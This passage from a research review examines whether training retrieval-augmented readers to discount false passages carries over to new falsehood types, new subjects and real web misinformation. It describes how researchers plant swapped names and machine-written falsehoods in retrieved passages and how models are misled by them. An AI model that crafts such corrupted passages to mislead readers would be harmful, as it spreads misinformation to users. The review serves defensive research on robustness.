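Three features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from the table. Hong and colleagues trained a separate model for each level of contamination, so the share of false passages in the test always matched the share in training. They argue that this is reasonable because a developer could estimate the share by sampling the web. They also trained each model only once, from a single random start. Finally, they don't make clear which model produced the figure for clean retrieval. If that model was trained on clean passages,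 the 0.1-point loss doesn't measure how much training on contaminated passages hurts performance.

The detector's performance helps explain the gain. With 25% of the test passages altered, 95.8% of the passages it flagged were altered, but it caught only 64.8% of the altered ones. When GPT-3.5 was prompted to find the altered passages itself, most of those it flagged were unaltered. When Hong and colleagues put the trained detector's verdicts into GPT-3.5's prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy at 35% contamination rose from 24.2% to 28.6%. That was still below the 36.8% it scored with no passages at all.

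FiD can recall few of the answers, yet its detector caught nearly two thirds of the altered passages. Much of that skill probably comes from detecting clumsy wording like that in the Buffalo Bills example. But memory may also help, because recognizing that an answer is implausible is easier than recalling the right one.

### The same swaps on other questions

Hong and colleagues then tested the reader on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, without further training. The questions were new, but they altered the passages with the same swapping procedure, so the test did not include a new kind of falsehood. The reader with the detector again did better than the one without it.

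This result doesn't establish that the detector avoids shortcuts, though they took it as a sign that it does. The procedure leaves the same traces in a passage about any subject, so a detector that looks for names that don't fit their sentences would also succeed on TriviaQA.

The detector kept most of its ability to recognize a swap when the questions changed. At 15% contamination, the share of flagged passages that were really altered fell from 93.6% on a sample of Natural Questions to 80.4% on TriviaQA. The detector also caught slightly fewer of the altered passages, 57.8% compared with 61.3%. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the unaltered passages on the familiar questions and about 2.6% on the new ones.

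### Machine-written falsehoods

Hong and colleagues knew that swapped names were a crude stand-in for real falsehoods, so they built a second collection called MacNoise. They asked a language model to rewrite each passage so that it gave a different answer to the question, at about the same length and without the original answer. In a passage about Victoria's Secret, for example, the swap changes the founder's name to Patrick Denham but leaves his wife as Gaye Raymond. The rewritten passage names the founder as John Thompson and his wife as Gaye Thompson, and explains how John's embarrassment in a department store led to the idea.

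The rewritten passages misled GPT-3.5 more than the swapped ones did, but the two kinds affected FiD about equally. With 35% of the Natural Questions passages altered, GPT-3.5 scored 16.0% on the rewritten passages and 22.7% on the swapped ones, compared with 50.4% on clean retrieval. FiD without the detector scored 28.5% on the rewritten passages and 28.1% on the swapped ones. The detector improved FiD's accuracy in every contaminated condition, by 1.2 to 2.3 points on Natural Questions and 4.7 to 12.2 points on TriviaQA.

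The detector behind these results was trained on machine-written passages, so the results do not test transfer from swaps to machine-written falsehoods. A different model wrote the test passages, and on TriviaQA the questions also differed from those in training, but the kind of falsehood was the same. Dividing the average gain on MacNoise (1.7 points on the development questions) by the average gain on swaps (6.2 points) gives about 0.3, but this is not a meaningful measure of retained gain because the two gains come from detectors with different training.

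The MacNoise gains are also unreliable because they come from samples of 256 questions. On swaps, the gain measured on a sample of that size was 1.2 points with 25% of passages altered and 10.2 points with 35%, while on the full test set the gains were 5.6 and 5.8 points. Accuracy gains also did not track how many false passages the detector caught. At 15% contamination, the detector trained on machine-written passages caught only 41.7% of the altered passages on TriviaQA, compared with 63.4% on Natural Questions, yet the reader gained more accuracy on TriviaQA. One possible reason is that more of the TriviaQA passages contain the answer, which leaves the reader more true passages to use.

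Hong and colleagues tested this in an additional experiment. They trained one detector on swaps only, one on machine-written passages only and one on both, then tested each on both kinds. They reported the scores in a chart, not a table, and concluded that a reader must be trained on both kinds to handle both at once. This is direct evidence against broad transfer, though it comes from one small model and a small sample.

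Even in this test, the machine-written alterations overlap with the name swaps. When Hong and colleagues sorted a sample of the alterations by hand, 24.0% were swapped names with the surrounding text adjusted to fit, 45.2% were small local revisions, and 21.9% were full rewrites. The rest added sentences to justify the new answer. A detector trained on swaps had therefore already seen falsehoods similar to some of those in the test, and it might have done worse on a wholly unfamiliar kind.

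### When practice on one edit hurts on another

The most thorough experiment on this question involves no retrieval. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied training sets that people had extended by editing examples just enough to change their correct labels. In one data set, SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Given a picture caption in which two children are eating pizza, the sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows. Changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" makes it a contradiction. The other data set, BoolQ, has yes-or-no questions.

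Joshi and He sorted the edits into six types: replacing a word, inserting words, replacing a phrase, changing a quantity, adding or removing a negation, and deleting words. They trained models on one type at a time and tested them on the others. They also trained a comparison model on the same number of unedited examples. They used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and trained every model five times. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, compared with training on unedited examples. Bold figures are for the type of edit used in training.

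| Data set and edit used in training | Word | Insertion | Phrase | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, word | **+4.5** | −6.3 | −5.3 | −4.5 | −3.3 | −4.0 |
| SNLI, insertion | −7.3 | **+4.4** | −6.2 | −8.1 | −14.3 | +4.0 |
| SNLI, phrase | +2.0 | +1.5 | **−1.5** | −3.1 | −2.5 | +4.4 |
| BoolQ, word | **+11.6** | +9.7 | +11.8 | +9.8 | +1.7 | – |
| BoolQ, negation | −2.6 | +8.3 | −2.2 | +0.8 | **+10.3** | – |
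| BoolQ, phrase | +6.5 | +7.8 | **+6.6** | +9.0 | +2.3 | – |

On SNLI, models trained on word replacements or insertions improved by more than four points on their own type and got worse on nine of the ten others. Individual results varied by up to about five points between training runs, so each figure is rough, but the pattern is consistent. The exception is phrase replacement, which produced small changes in both directions and no gain even on its own type. Joshi and He suggest that phrase replacement carries over better because it is a broad category that includes replacing a single word.

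Results on BoolQ were more encouraging. Training on replaced words retained about 0.8 of its gain on insertions and quantities and all of it on phrases, but only about 0.15 on negations. Training on negations lowered accuracy on replaced words and phrases. An average over the held-out types would have hidden that the failures mostly involve negation.

Joshi and He explain the harm with a simple linear model. Every example has robust features, which predict the label everywhere, and spurious features, which predict it only in the training data. An edit changes one robust feature to the value typical of the opposite label. The original and the edited copy then have opposite labels but share all their other features, so those features no longer predict the label in the training data. This is the intended result for spurious features, but the model also learns to ignore robust features that nobody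 edited.

The harm this does depends on how much of the robust signal the edits change. In the linear model, the robust and spurious features are equally strong, and the error is the squared distance from the predictions of an ideal model that uses only the robust features. Training on the edits increases this error, compared with training without them, if the edited features make up less than (1 + √13)/6, or about 77%, of the robust signal. Real data won't follow this threshold exactly.

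The same reasoning may apply to swapped names. A passage with a swapped name has the same source and style as the original and differs only in that name, so training on such pairs does not teach a detector to use any other cue. The detector would then have little basis for flagging an article that gets every name and date right but leaves out a decisive fact.

BoolQ might have come out better because a smaller share of its training examples were edited copies, 683 of 9,427 compared with half in SNLI. The ordinary examples in BoolQ could have kept the other features useful. This is only a guess, since the two data sets differ in many other ways, but anyone training a reader on altered passages could easily test it by varying the share of edited examples.

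Joshi and He started with insertions and added other types of edit one at a time, keeping the total at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MNLI, a separate set of sentence pairs, rose with the number of types. More examples of the same edits were less useful. Beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary SNLI data did better on MNLI than edited data of the same size. On the edited SNLI set, the older BERT rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, while the stronger RoBERTa fell from 73.8% to 70.0%.

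Hand-edited training data is meant to remove shortcuts, but the editors' habits can also reinforce them. In SNLI, sentences containing a word such as "not" were already more likely to be contradictions, and the edited examples made the link stronger. On MNLI examples that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

None of these models had to decide which of several passages to trust, so the numbers don't transfer to retrieval readers. The mechanism is still relevant because it needs only a training set of near-identical pairs, and researchers usually make false passages in such pairs.

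### What newer trained readers have shown

More recent readers are much larger, but they are mostly tested on the kinds of falsehood they were trained on. Tu and colleagues, for example, used the same kinds of bad passage in training and testing, including random mixtures of them.

With 40% of passages replaced, training raised the Llama reader's score from 38.2% to 44.5% on related but useless passages, from 38.3% to 44.3% on irrelevant ones and from 32.8% to 44.2% on false ones. The trained reader scored about the same whatever was wrong with the passages. But its training had included every kind in the test, so the similar scores don't show that the skill is general. The reader also gained 4.6 points on the original passages, so part of the improvement comes from better question answering overall.

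One of their control experiments comes closer to a transfer test. They trained a model to label passages as helpful or defective, but to answer questions using only the original passages, never deliberately falsified ones. When all five passages were false, it scored 22.7%, compared with 9.0% for the untrained model and 33.8% for the full method. Learning to label false passages therefore partly carried over to answering questions, though the score was still below the 26.5% that the untrained model reached from memory. The skill transferred from one task to another, with the same kind of falsehood in both.

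Results on irrelevant text don't show whether the skill extends to new kinds of falsehood. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that training on mathematics problems full of distracting quantities also helped on out-of-distribution problems. But those quantities have no bearing on the answer, so a model can learn to leave them out without judging whether a statement is true.

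*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) does change the kind of falsehood between training and test, though it measures actions instead of answers. The study trained LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 249 machine-written false notices, such as fake payment requests, paired with refusals, and 249 genuine notices paired with the correct action. A control model trained for just as long on genuine notices only. The test used false claims from fact-checking archives and scam text messages, adapted so that a model could act on them with simulated tools such as a payment system.

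Across three training runs, training reduced harmful actions on this unfamiliar material when the model first had to rate the message's credibility. Without that step, the protection was weaker, and for LLaMA it was unstable from run to run. The rating step also helped without training. On a separate set of 196 constructed notices, the untrained LLaMA model took the harmful action 98% of the time without it and 75% with it. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore depend on a prompt that reminds the model to be suspicious, which ordinary users won't supply.

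### A leave-one-kind-out matrix

In the missing experiment, researchers would train one reader on several kinds of falsehood. They would then train further readers, each with one kind left out and more examples of the others to keep the training set the same size. They would test every reader, including the untrained one, on every kind, using the same test. The table shows what the results might look like, with invented accuracy figures in per cent and the left-out kind in bold.

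| Reader | Changed fact | Reversed statement | Invented detail | Misleading framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40 | 42 | 38 | 45 |
| Trained on all four | 56 | 54 | 52 | 53 |
| No changed facts in training | **53** | 54 | 52 | 53 |
| No reversed statements in training | 56 | **46** | 52 | 53 |
| No invented details in training | 56 | 54 | **49** | 52 |
| No misleading framing in training | 56 | 55 | 53 | **46** |

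Each column compares a reader's score on a kind of falsehood it was not trained on with the score of a reader trained on that kind. Without seeing any changed facts in training, the reader gains 13 of the 16 points that training on them would add. For misleading framing, it gains one of eight. This reader has learned to check facts but has barely learned to notice a slanted account. Any bold figure below the untrained score would show the kind of harm that Joshi and He found.

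The four kinds of falsehood come from *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which tests long answers to open questions. GPT-4o-mini rewrote retrieved passages with as few changes as possible. An "unambiguous" edit changes one checkable fact, such as a year. A "conflicting" edit paraphrases the passage and reverses a claim, for example from "was not convicted" to "was convicted". A "misleading" edit keeps true statements but omits a condition or stresses a rare exception. A "fabricated" edit adds something that doesn't exist, such as an invented committee. The instructions also require at least one verifiable error in every passage, so the misleading edits may contain plain false facts too, which is worth checking before using them.

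MIRAGE can't show whether a trained reader generalizes, because it filters passages and doesn't train the reader. It splits the passages into sentences, uses a separate model to judge which sentences support or contradict each other, and removes the inconsistent ones. If too many contradictions remain, or the sentences left come from too few websites, it withholds the passages and the reader answers from memory.

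When half the passages were polluted, MIRAGE raised GPT-4o-mini's average factuality score from 53.9% to 83.4%. When all of them were polluted, the model scored 39.9% with the passages, 75.9% without them and 78.0% with MIRAGE, so most of the gain came from ignoring the passages. The filter relies on false statements tending to contradict each other. Paraphrased copies of one false claim, like the echoes in *EchoSpec*, would agree with each other and might pass the filter.

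A brief literature search in October 2026 found no complete matrix of this kind for a reader trained on retrieved passages. Hong and colleagues' tests of three detectors on two kinds of falsehood come closest. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* left out one kind of alteration at a time, but for a model that ranks passages, and it altered the questions instead of the passages.

Suitable test material exists. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) supplies more than ten million machine-written false passages, divided into three types, six styles (including news reports and blogs) and twelve subject areas. Yang, Ma and Du use four kinds of corruption at three levels of severity, and leave testing defences to future work. In their results, moderate contradictions sometimes did more damage than obvious ones, so a reader trained only on obvious contradictions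 may have seen only the easier cases. This is a reason to include severity in the matrix.

With four kinds, the matrix requires five trained readers, or fifteen if each training is repeated three times. The repeats matter because the results of Joshi and He varied so much between runs. The kinds also have to be distinct, or a reader's training will include the left-out kind under a different label, as happened with a detector trained on swaps in MacNoise. The same language models should write every kind, so that a low score on the left-out kind can't be due only to an unfamiliar style.

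## Does the skill extend to new subjects and new types of question?

A model trained on trivia questions may later be used to answer questions about drug doses or company accounts. Even if the false passages resemble those from its training, the subject may be new, and the questions may require something different, such as several steps of reasoning or a paragraph-long answer. Researchers have tested both changes, but mostly with irrelevant passages rather than false ones.

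### A 2023 test on unfamiliar questions

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-13B to break a question into smaller ones, receiving one passage for each, until it can answer the original question. In training, the passage at each step was equally likely to be the top search result, a low-ranked result or a passage retrieved for a different question.

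To test generalization, a reader was trained on two question sets together and tested on two others. Of the training sets, 2WikiMultiHopQA has questions that spell out their steps, such as where the father of Isabella of Bourbon died, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that leave the steps unstated, such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift an adult black rhinoceros. The test sets were Bamboogle, with 120 questions that spell out their steps, and Fermi, with 286 estimation problems such as how many high fives LeBron James has given or received.

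They compared this reader with two others trained on the same questions, one without passages and one with only the top search results. They trained each of them three times. The table also includes the untrained model. Bamboogle scores measure word overlap with the reference answer, and Fermi scores measure how close the estimate is in order of magnitude.

| Test set and passage supplied | Untrained | Trained without passages | Trained on top results | Trained on mixed passages |
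|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle, none | 47.4 | 40.8 | – | – |
| Bamboogle, top result | 68.0 | 57.4 | 61.3 | 64.7 |
| Bamboogle, low-ranked | 41.4 | 33.1 | 39.2 | 42.0 |
| Bamboogle, random | 39.5 | 29.8 | 38.4 | 43.6 |
| Fermi, none | 27.7 | 29.3 | – | – |
| Fermi, top result | 27.4 | 31.3 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| Fermi, low-ranked | 24.0 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 27.9 |
| Fermi, random | 22.1 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.6 |

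On Bamboogle, the reader trained on mixed passages beat the other trained readers with every kind of passage, but on Fermi the three trained readers were close. Yoran and colleagues say the mixed-passage reader was the best trained reader, or within one standard deviation of the best, in every setting. That description is generous for Fermi with the top retrieved result, where it trailed by 2.1 points and the two readers' standard deviations were 1.6 and 1.2.

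Two results puzzled the researchers. When tested without passages, the reader trained without passages scored 40.8 on Bamboogle and the untrained model scored 47.4, so training had made the model worse at questions of a slightly different style. On Fermi, the reader trained on mixed passages scored 27.9 with low-ranked passages and 27.6 with random ones, compared with 29.3 for the reader trained and tested without any. A fully robust reader would have matched that score, though the gap amounts to only four or five questions.

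The prompts make both results hard to interpret. Fermi requires an equation before the final answer, which the training data never did, so Yoran and colleagues put one worked example in each trained reader's prompt. The untrained model had four examples on Bamboogle and five on Fermi. It could therefore have done better because it had more examples or because the trained readers failed to generalize, and the authors mention both possibilities. Testing the untrained model with the same single example would distinguish between these explanations.

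The retained gain also depends on the control. With random passages, the reader trained on mixed passages beat the untrained model by 14.6 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 11.5 on StrategyQA, and by 4.1 and 5.5 points on the two new sets, a retained gain of 0.37. Compared with the reader trained without passages, it gained 1.2 and 3.3 points on the familiar sets and 13.8 and 2.3 on the new ones, a retained gain of 3.6. The second ratio is high largely because the reader trained without passages did badly on Bamboogle. Neither ratio is a proper measurement, because the familiar scores also come from readers trained on one set at a time.

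### Off-topic passages are an easier problem

A model can ignore a random passage without judging whether it is true, as it can with the distracting quantities in mathematics problems. False passages are designed to be on topic, so the model can't rule them out by relevance alone.

In the same paper, Yoran and colleagues also tested a filter with the untrained model, which answered each question twice, once with the passage and once without. A small model trained on sentence pairs checked whether the passage supported the first answer, and the system used the second answer if it did not. With random passages, the system scored 47.4 on Bamboogle and 27.7 on Fermi, exactly what the model scored from memory and slightly better than the trained reader. With good passages, however, the filter cut the Bamboogle score from 68.0 to 55.9. The filter would probably do nothing against a false passage,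 because a passage that states a false answer does support that answer.

Lee and colleagues later tested the reader that Yoran's group had released, which was trained only on Natural Questions. It averaged 56.1% across seven question sets, compared with 59.9% for an untrained Llama 2 of the same size. It also lost 7.6 points on Natural Questions, its own training set, so the lower average may come from a mismatch in the prompt or the base model.

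Their own method did much better on new questions. It finds the neurons most involved in processing relevant and irrelevant passages, then trains them and the layers where they cluster so that the model writes nothing when no passage helps and otherwise summarizes the useful part. After training only on HotpotQA, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose by 6.8 points on HotpotQA and by an average of 6.1 points on the six other sets, a retained gain of 0.9.

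Most of that gain came from finding answers that were in the passages. On the three sets that Lee and colleagues analysed, accuracy rose by 7.6 to 11.4 points when the passages contained the answer and by 2.9 to 5.3 points when they did not. The six new sets, which range from search-engine queries to school science, also cover much the same general knowledge as HotpotQA.

### Thirteen domains, and the form of the answer

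*Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (Misrahi, Chirkova and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider change of subject. The researchers assembled questions from eight sources covering 13 domains, including biomedical research, Covid-19, finance, film plots, university syllabuses, IBM technical support and online forums on cooking or grammar. They trained reader models on about 450,000 general-knowledge questions, each with five retrieved passages, and tested them on the other domains without further training.

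The table shows a language-model judge's scores, out of 100, for Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model. One reader was trained on the short reference answers in the question sets, and another on longer answers that Mistral-7B had written from the same passages.

| Questions | Untrained | Trained on short answers | Trained on model-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (as in training) | 53 | 65 | 64 |
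| Biomedical | 59 | 63 | 67 |
| Trivia with web results | 53 | 68 | 70 |
| Films, syllabuses and technical support | 44 | 41 | 49 |
| Finance and forum questions with long answers | 52 | 42 | 61 |

The reader trained on short answers kept a third of its gain on biomedical questions but did worse than the untrained model on the last two groups. The two larger models gained or lost only a point on biomedical questions and lost 12 points on long answers. The training data already contained about 62,000 quiz questions from TriviaQA, so the excellent trivia result may not show transfer.

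The failure on long-answer finance and cooking questions had more to do with the form of the answer than with the subject. Both readers learned from the same general-knowledge questions, but the one trained on model-written answers gained nine points on these long-answer questions. Readers trained to reply in a few words kept doing so when a question called for an explanation. The judge may favour longer replies, so part of the nine-point gain could be due to style.

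Misrahi and colleagues then tried training with distractors, replacing the least relevant of the five passages with documents drawn at random. For the reader trained on short answers, the distractors lowered the score on ordinary retrieval by one to four points in every group. They conclude that training with distractors does not necessarily make a model more robust in new domains.

They also report a robustness ratio, the number of correct answers with noisy passages divided by the number with ordinary ones. It compares one reader under two conditions, whereas retained gain compares the effect of training under two conditions. The ratio can mislead on its own. On biomedical, technical and financial questions with four of the five passages replaced at random, the ratio was 0.88 for the untrained model and 0.98 for the reader trained on short answers with distractors. But the untrained model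 scored 58 with ordinary passages and the trained reader scored 48, so the untrained model still gave more correct answers with noisy passages, roughly 51 per hundred compared with 47.

Training with distractors did help the reader trained on model-written answers. By the same rough multiplication, its noisy score on those subjects rose from about 52 to 57. But that test used the same kind of noise as its training. When the test used 20 retrieved passages instead of five, its ratio fell from 0.96 to 0.91. The benefit carried over to new subjects better than to new noise, which fits the pattern Joshi and He found with edited sentences.

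### Questions that take several steps

Passages can mislead a model at different steps depending on the question. Yoran and colleagues examined by hand 240 cases in which the untrained model answered correctly without passages and wrongly with them. With low-ranked passages, 68% of the errors on 2WikiMultiHopQA were in the answers to intermediate questions, while 77% of those on StrategyQA, where the model has to work out the steps for itself, were in the intermediate questions themselves. With random passages, the model failed to reach a final answer within five steps on more than a third of the questions in each set, usually because it was stuck in a loop.

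False passages would make multi-step questions harder to score. Suppose a question asks where Isabella of Bourbon's father died, and a false passage names the wrong man as her father. The reader then finds a true passage about where that man died, and nothing later contradicts the mistake. Its final answer is wrong but is not the planted name, so checking only final answers for planted falsehoods would miss the error. A test with multi-step questions has to record the intermediate answers too.

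Gains on single-step and multi-step questions are also hard to compare. Suppose a reader handles each step correctly with the same probability, independently of the others, and training raises that probability from *p* to *q*. Accuracy then rises by *q* − *p* on single-step questions and by *q*² − *p*² on two-step questions, so the two-step gain is *p* + *q* times the single-step gain. The retained gain would be 1.5 for a reader that improves from 0.7 to 0.8 per step, but 0.7 for one that improves from 0.3 to 0.4, though both learned something that applies equally well at every step.

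The same scoring problem affects *RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine models on 6,000 questions about finance, economics and public policy. None had been trained specifically to discount unreliable sources. Their robustness scores were higher on single-step questions than on multi-step ones in most domains, and the gap was wider for smaller models. But the score rises when a model answers correctly, so harder questions lower it even if bad passages do no extra damage.

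### What the reader already knows

A change of subject usually changes how much the reader can recall, and this alone can produce almost any retained gain. Suppose a reader's only skill is keeping to its memory, and it can recall the answers to a share *k* of the questions in a subject. False passages make it abandon those answers in a share *a* of cases before training and a smaller share *b* afterward. Training then raises its accuracy by *k*(*a* − *b*). If *a* and *b* are the same in both subjects, the retained gain is *k* in the new subject divided by *k* in the old one.

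Suppose this reader recalls 60% of the answers in trivia and 20% in medicine. Its retained gain is one third from trivia to medicine and 3 in the other direction. The reader never weighed one passage against another in either subject, but a researcher might conclude from these figures that discounting carries over poorly to medicine. The successful transfer of Hong and colleagues' detector to TriviaQA may also reflect recall, since GPT-3.5 recalled more of the answers there.

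One safeguard is to report the ratio of closed-book accuracies next to the retained gain. If the two are close, memory is a likely explanation. A better safeguard is to score the questions that the untrained model answers correctly without passages separately from those it gets wrong. Zeng and colleagues build this distinction into their definition of robustness. If a model can answer a question correctly from memory, it must stay correct whatever passages it receives. If it can't, it must answer correctly when a passage supplies the answer and otherwise reply that the information is missing.

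Their prompt conflicts with the definition, however. It tells the model to answer strictly from the passages, and one of its worked examples replies "no such info" to a question that the passage doesn't answer. A model that obeys will lose marks on questions it could have answered from memory. This may partly explain why the scores for altered passages were low, between 0.36 and 0.51 for all nine models. One of these alterations deletes the answer from the passage without adding anything false, so even a perfect score on it would not show that a model resists false information.

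Splitting the questions by closed-book result is also imperfect, because some correct answers are guesses. The untrained Llama 2 answered 65.6% of the StrategyQA questions correctly without passages, but guessing on yes-or-no questions gives about 50%. The syllabus questions of Misrahi and colleagues have a different problem. They describe these as questions that a model cannot answer without outside information, yet Llama-3-8B scored 40% without passages and only 26% with them. One sample question has "No/insufficient information" as its reference answer, so the higher score may come from "don't know" answers being marked correct. Asking each closed-book question several times and counting "don't know" answers separately would largely fix both problems.

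A model can also know too little to answer a question but enough to find a false answer implausible. Sorting questions by closed-book accuracy can't filter out this partial knowledge.

### Facts the reader cannot know

The decisive test therefore uses facts that are invented or newer than the model's training. The test should separate two kinds of newer facts. Some are entirely new, such as a company's sales in a quarter after training ended, while others replace a fact the model learned. For example, Kazakhstan renamed its capital Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed it back to Astana in 2022, so a model whose training ended in 2021 will recall Nur-Sultan. If training to discount unreliable sources has only taught the model to rely on its memory, the model will reject a true passage that gives Astana, and its accuracy on such questions should fall. A model that has learned to weigh the passages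 should improve on both kinds.

The benchmark of Zeng and colleagues can be extended with new facts as new documents appear, because a program writes its questions. The program uses GPT-4.1 to extract facts from company filings, economic surveys and reports on housing programmes, with each fact consisting of two entities and the relation between them. It links facts that share an entity, then writes questions from single or linked facts. A second model discards the poor questions. Some of the economic surveys date back to 2020, so researchers would still have to check that a model scores close to zero on the questions without passages.

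When a test uses invented facts, the researchers decide what is true and the model can't answer from memory. The passages must therefore contain evidence for choosing an answer, such as two independent reports that agree, a dated correction or a contradiction inside the false account. If one true and one false passage differ only in the answer, the model can only guess, and the right response is to abstain. The type of evidence must also vary between questions, or a model could pass just by counting passages. A model may also treat passages about invented places and companies as fiction. Adding questions about real facts from after the model's training would show whether that matters.

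Separate studies have tested a change of subject and resistance to false passages in a specialist field. *ReFilter* (2026) trains on general data and then answers questions from five medical sets without medical training. Its average score is up to 1.78 points above the strongest competing method, a small lead that doesn't measure resistance to false medical claims. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi and Bigdeli, 2025) supplies harmful and adversarial documents on common health questions. Adversarial documents made answers much less accurate, but models could remain accurate when helpful documents were also present. The experiment compares documents and question phrasings, and doesn't test the effect of training.

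To combine the two, researchers could use Zeng and colleagues' questions, which are already split into training and test sets for each field, with about 16,000 training questions in finance, 11,500 in economics and 14,600 in policy. They would replace the answer in some passages with a false one, using the same procedure in all three fields, then train a separate reader on each field and test it on all three. If closed-book accuracy were close to zero everywhere, differences in recall could not produce the retained gain.

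## Do results on synthetic edits predict behaviour on real web misinformation?

Researchers created nearly all the false passages described so far, so they knew exactly what was false and where. Misleading text on the web is often less clear-cut. It may quote a real statistic from the wrong year, present an opinion as a finding, or leave out a failed trial. A gain on synthetic edits is useful in a deployed model only if it carries over to this kind of text.

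Three collections of real text, covering fact-checked claims from several countries, US politics and health, allow part of that comparison. Apart from one comparison that included fine-tuned models, the studies described here tested released models on them without further training, and none reports a gain from training that carried over to real text. They instead show whether models treat real passages the way synthetic tests suggest.

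### Real evidence and made-up evidence

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a data set called DRUID from 1,329 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. The claims come from seven sources covering science and politics in the US, Northern Ireland, India, Sri Lanka and elsewhere. Each claim has up to five passages. One is the fact-checker's summary. To find the rest, the researchers split the top 20 results from both Google and Bing into paragraphs and kept those that a commercial model ranked highest. Two crowd workers read each of the 5,490 claim-passage pairs and recorded whether the passage was relevant and whether it supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient to settle it.

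About half of the automatically retrieved passages took no clear stance or contained too little to settle the claim. Synthetic sets leave out such passages because their writers make sure each one contains an answer.

The researchers compared DRUID with two popular synthetic sets. CounterFact pairs a false one-sentence claim with a passage that either repeats the claim or restores the correct name. In ConflictQA, a language model wrote the claims, and many of the passages for and against them are also machine-written. The researchers converted both sets to DRUID's format, so that a model answered "True", "False" or "None" to each claim, once without the passage and once with it.

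Their measure, called accumulated context usage (ACU), looks at the probability the model gives to each of the three answers. Let *P* be an answer's probability without the passage and *P′* its probability with it. The change is scaled by how far the probability could have moved:

Δ = (*P′* − *P*) ÷ (1 − *P*) if the probability rose, and Δ = (*P′* − *P*) ÷ *P* if it fell

ACU is the average of the three changes, after reversing the sign for the two answers the passage counts against. It runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a model gives "True" 0.5, "False" 0.3 and "None" 0.2 for a claim, and a refuting passage moves these to 0.3, 0.65 and 0.05. The scaled changes are −0.4, 0.5 and −0.75, so the ACU is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.75) ÷ 3 = 0.55. A negative score means the model moved away from the answer the passage supports, which the researchers call context-repulsion.

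On both synthetic sets, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B used supporting passages much more than refuting ones. Refuting passages often produced negative scores, meaning the models moved away from what the passage said, and this effect was strongest on ConflictQA. On DRUID, which uses retrieved text, negative scores were rare and the models also moved less towards supporting passages. The synthetic results alone would therefore overstate how readily these models accept passages that agree with a claim and how strongly they resist passages that disagree.

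The researchers attribute the difference to how the synthetic sets were built. Llama 2 wrote the ConflictQA claims and ChatGPT wrote some of the supporting passages, so those passages tend to match what similar models learned in training. The models predict CounterFact's odd sentences poorly, which may explain why they fail to follow even a passage that restores the true fact.

Synthetic sets also overstate how often a passage contradicts the model's memory. For Llama, the rate was 97.4% for supporting passages in CounterFact and 71.2% for refuting passages in ConflictQA, but 58.1% for supporting passages in DRUID. The comparison is rough because it mixes supporting and refuting passages, and 58.1% is still a high rate.

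No single property of a passage was a good predictor of whether a model would use it. Overlap between the wording of the claim and the passage was correlated with use in ConflictQA but hardly at all in DRUID. Llama and Pythia were more likely to follow a refuting passage if it came from a fact-checking site, perhaps because such pages discuss the claim directly and in assertive language. These are correlations, and many properties of web pages vary together.

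DRUID is seriously limited as a test of discounting because ACU rewards a model for moving towards whatever the passage says, whether or not it is true. A model that rightly discounted a false web page would therefore score lower. Since fact-checkers had judged every claim, researchers could instead reward a model only for following passages whose stance agrees with the fact-checkers.

### A trained reader on DRUID

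In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) went on to compare seven methods for changing how much a model relies on its passages. They tested 11 models on CounterFact, DRUID and Natural Questions with swapped names. One method was fine-tuning on a mixture of relevant, irrelevant, conflicting and missing passages. This appears to be the closest anyone has come to testing a specially trained reader on DRUID.

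On CounterFact passages that contradict the model's memory, fine-tuning, rewording the prompt and adjusting some of the model's internal components each brought every model that was not already perfect to a score of nearly 1. None of these methods produced a comparable improvement on Natural Questions or DRUID, the two more realistic sets. Averaged over all three kinds of passage, every method's net gain on those two sets was close to zero, because methods that made a model follow relevant passages also made it follow irrelevant ones, and methods that made it ignore irrelevant passages also made it ignore relevant ones.

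This result is the clearest sign so far that a training gain on synthetic conflicts may not appear on real text. But the fine-tuning taught models to follow passages, which is nearly the opposite of discounting them. The score counts a model as right when it gives the answer that a relevant passage promotes, so a perfect score on CounterFact requires answering that Barack Obama was born in France whenever the passage says so. Whether training models to discount passages carries over any better is still unknown.

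The DRUID part also provides little evidence about irrelevant passages, which make up only 0.4% of its 4,302 test samples, or about 17. The best-balanced method on DRUID scored 94.12% on them, which is 16 out of 17.

### Political claims and Reddit posts

RAGuard tests models on text from people trying to persuade each other. It was introduced in *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the one behind RARE. It contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates between 2000 and 2024, with verdicts from the fact-checking organization PolitiFact. Half are true and half are false. For each claim, the researchers searched Google using keywords suggested by GPT-4 and kept the first ten Reddit posts returned. The final collection has 16,331 posts averaging 161 words.

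The misleading label also depends on GPT-4. GPT-4 judged each claim using only one post, and the researchers compared its verdict with PolitiFact's. They labelled the post supporting if GPT-4 was right (16.4% of posts), misleading if it was wrong (11.1%), and unrelated if GPT-4 considered the post irrelevant (72.5%). A misleading post in RAGuard is therefore one that led GPT-4 to a wrong verdict, and it may contain no false statement.

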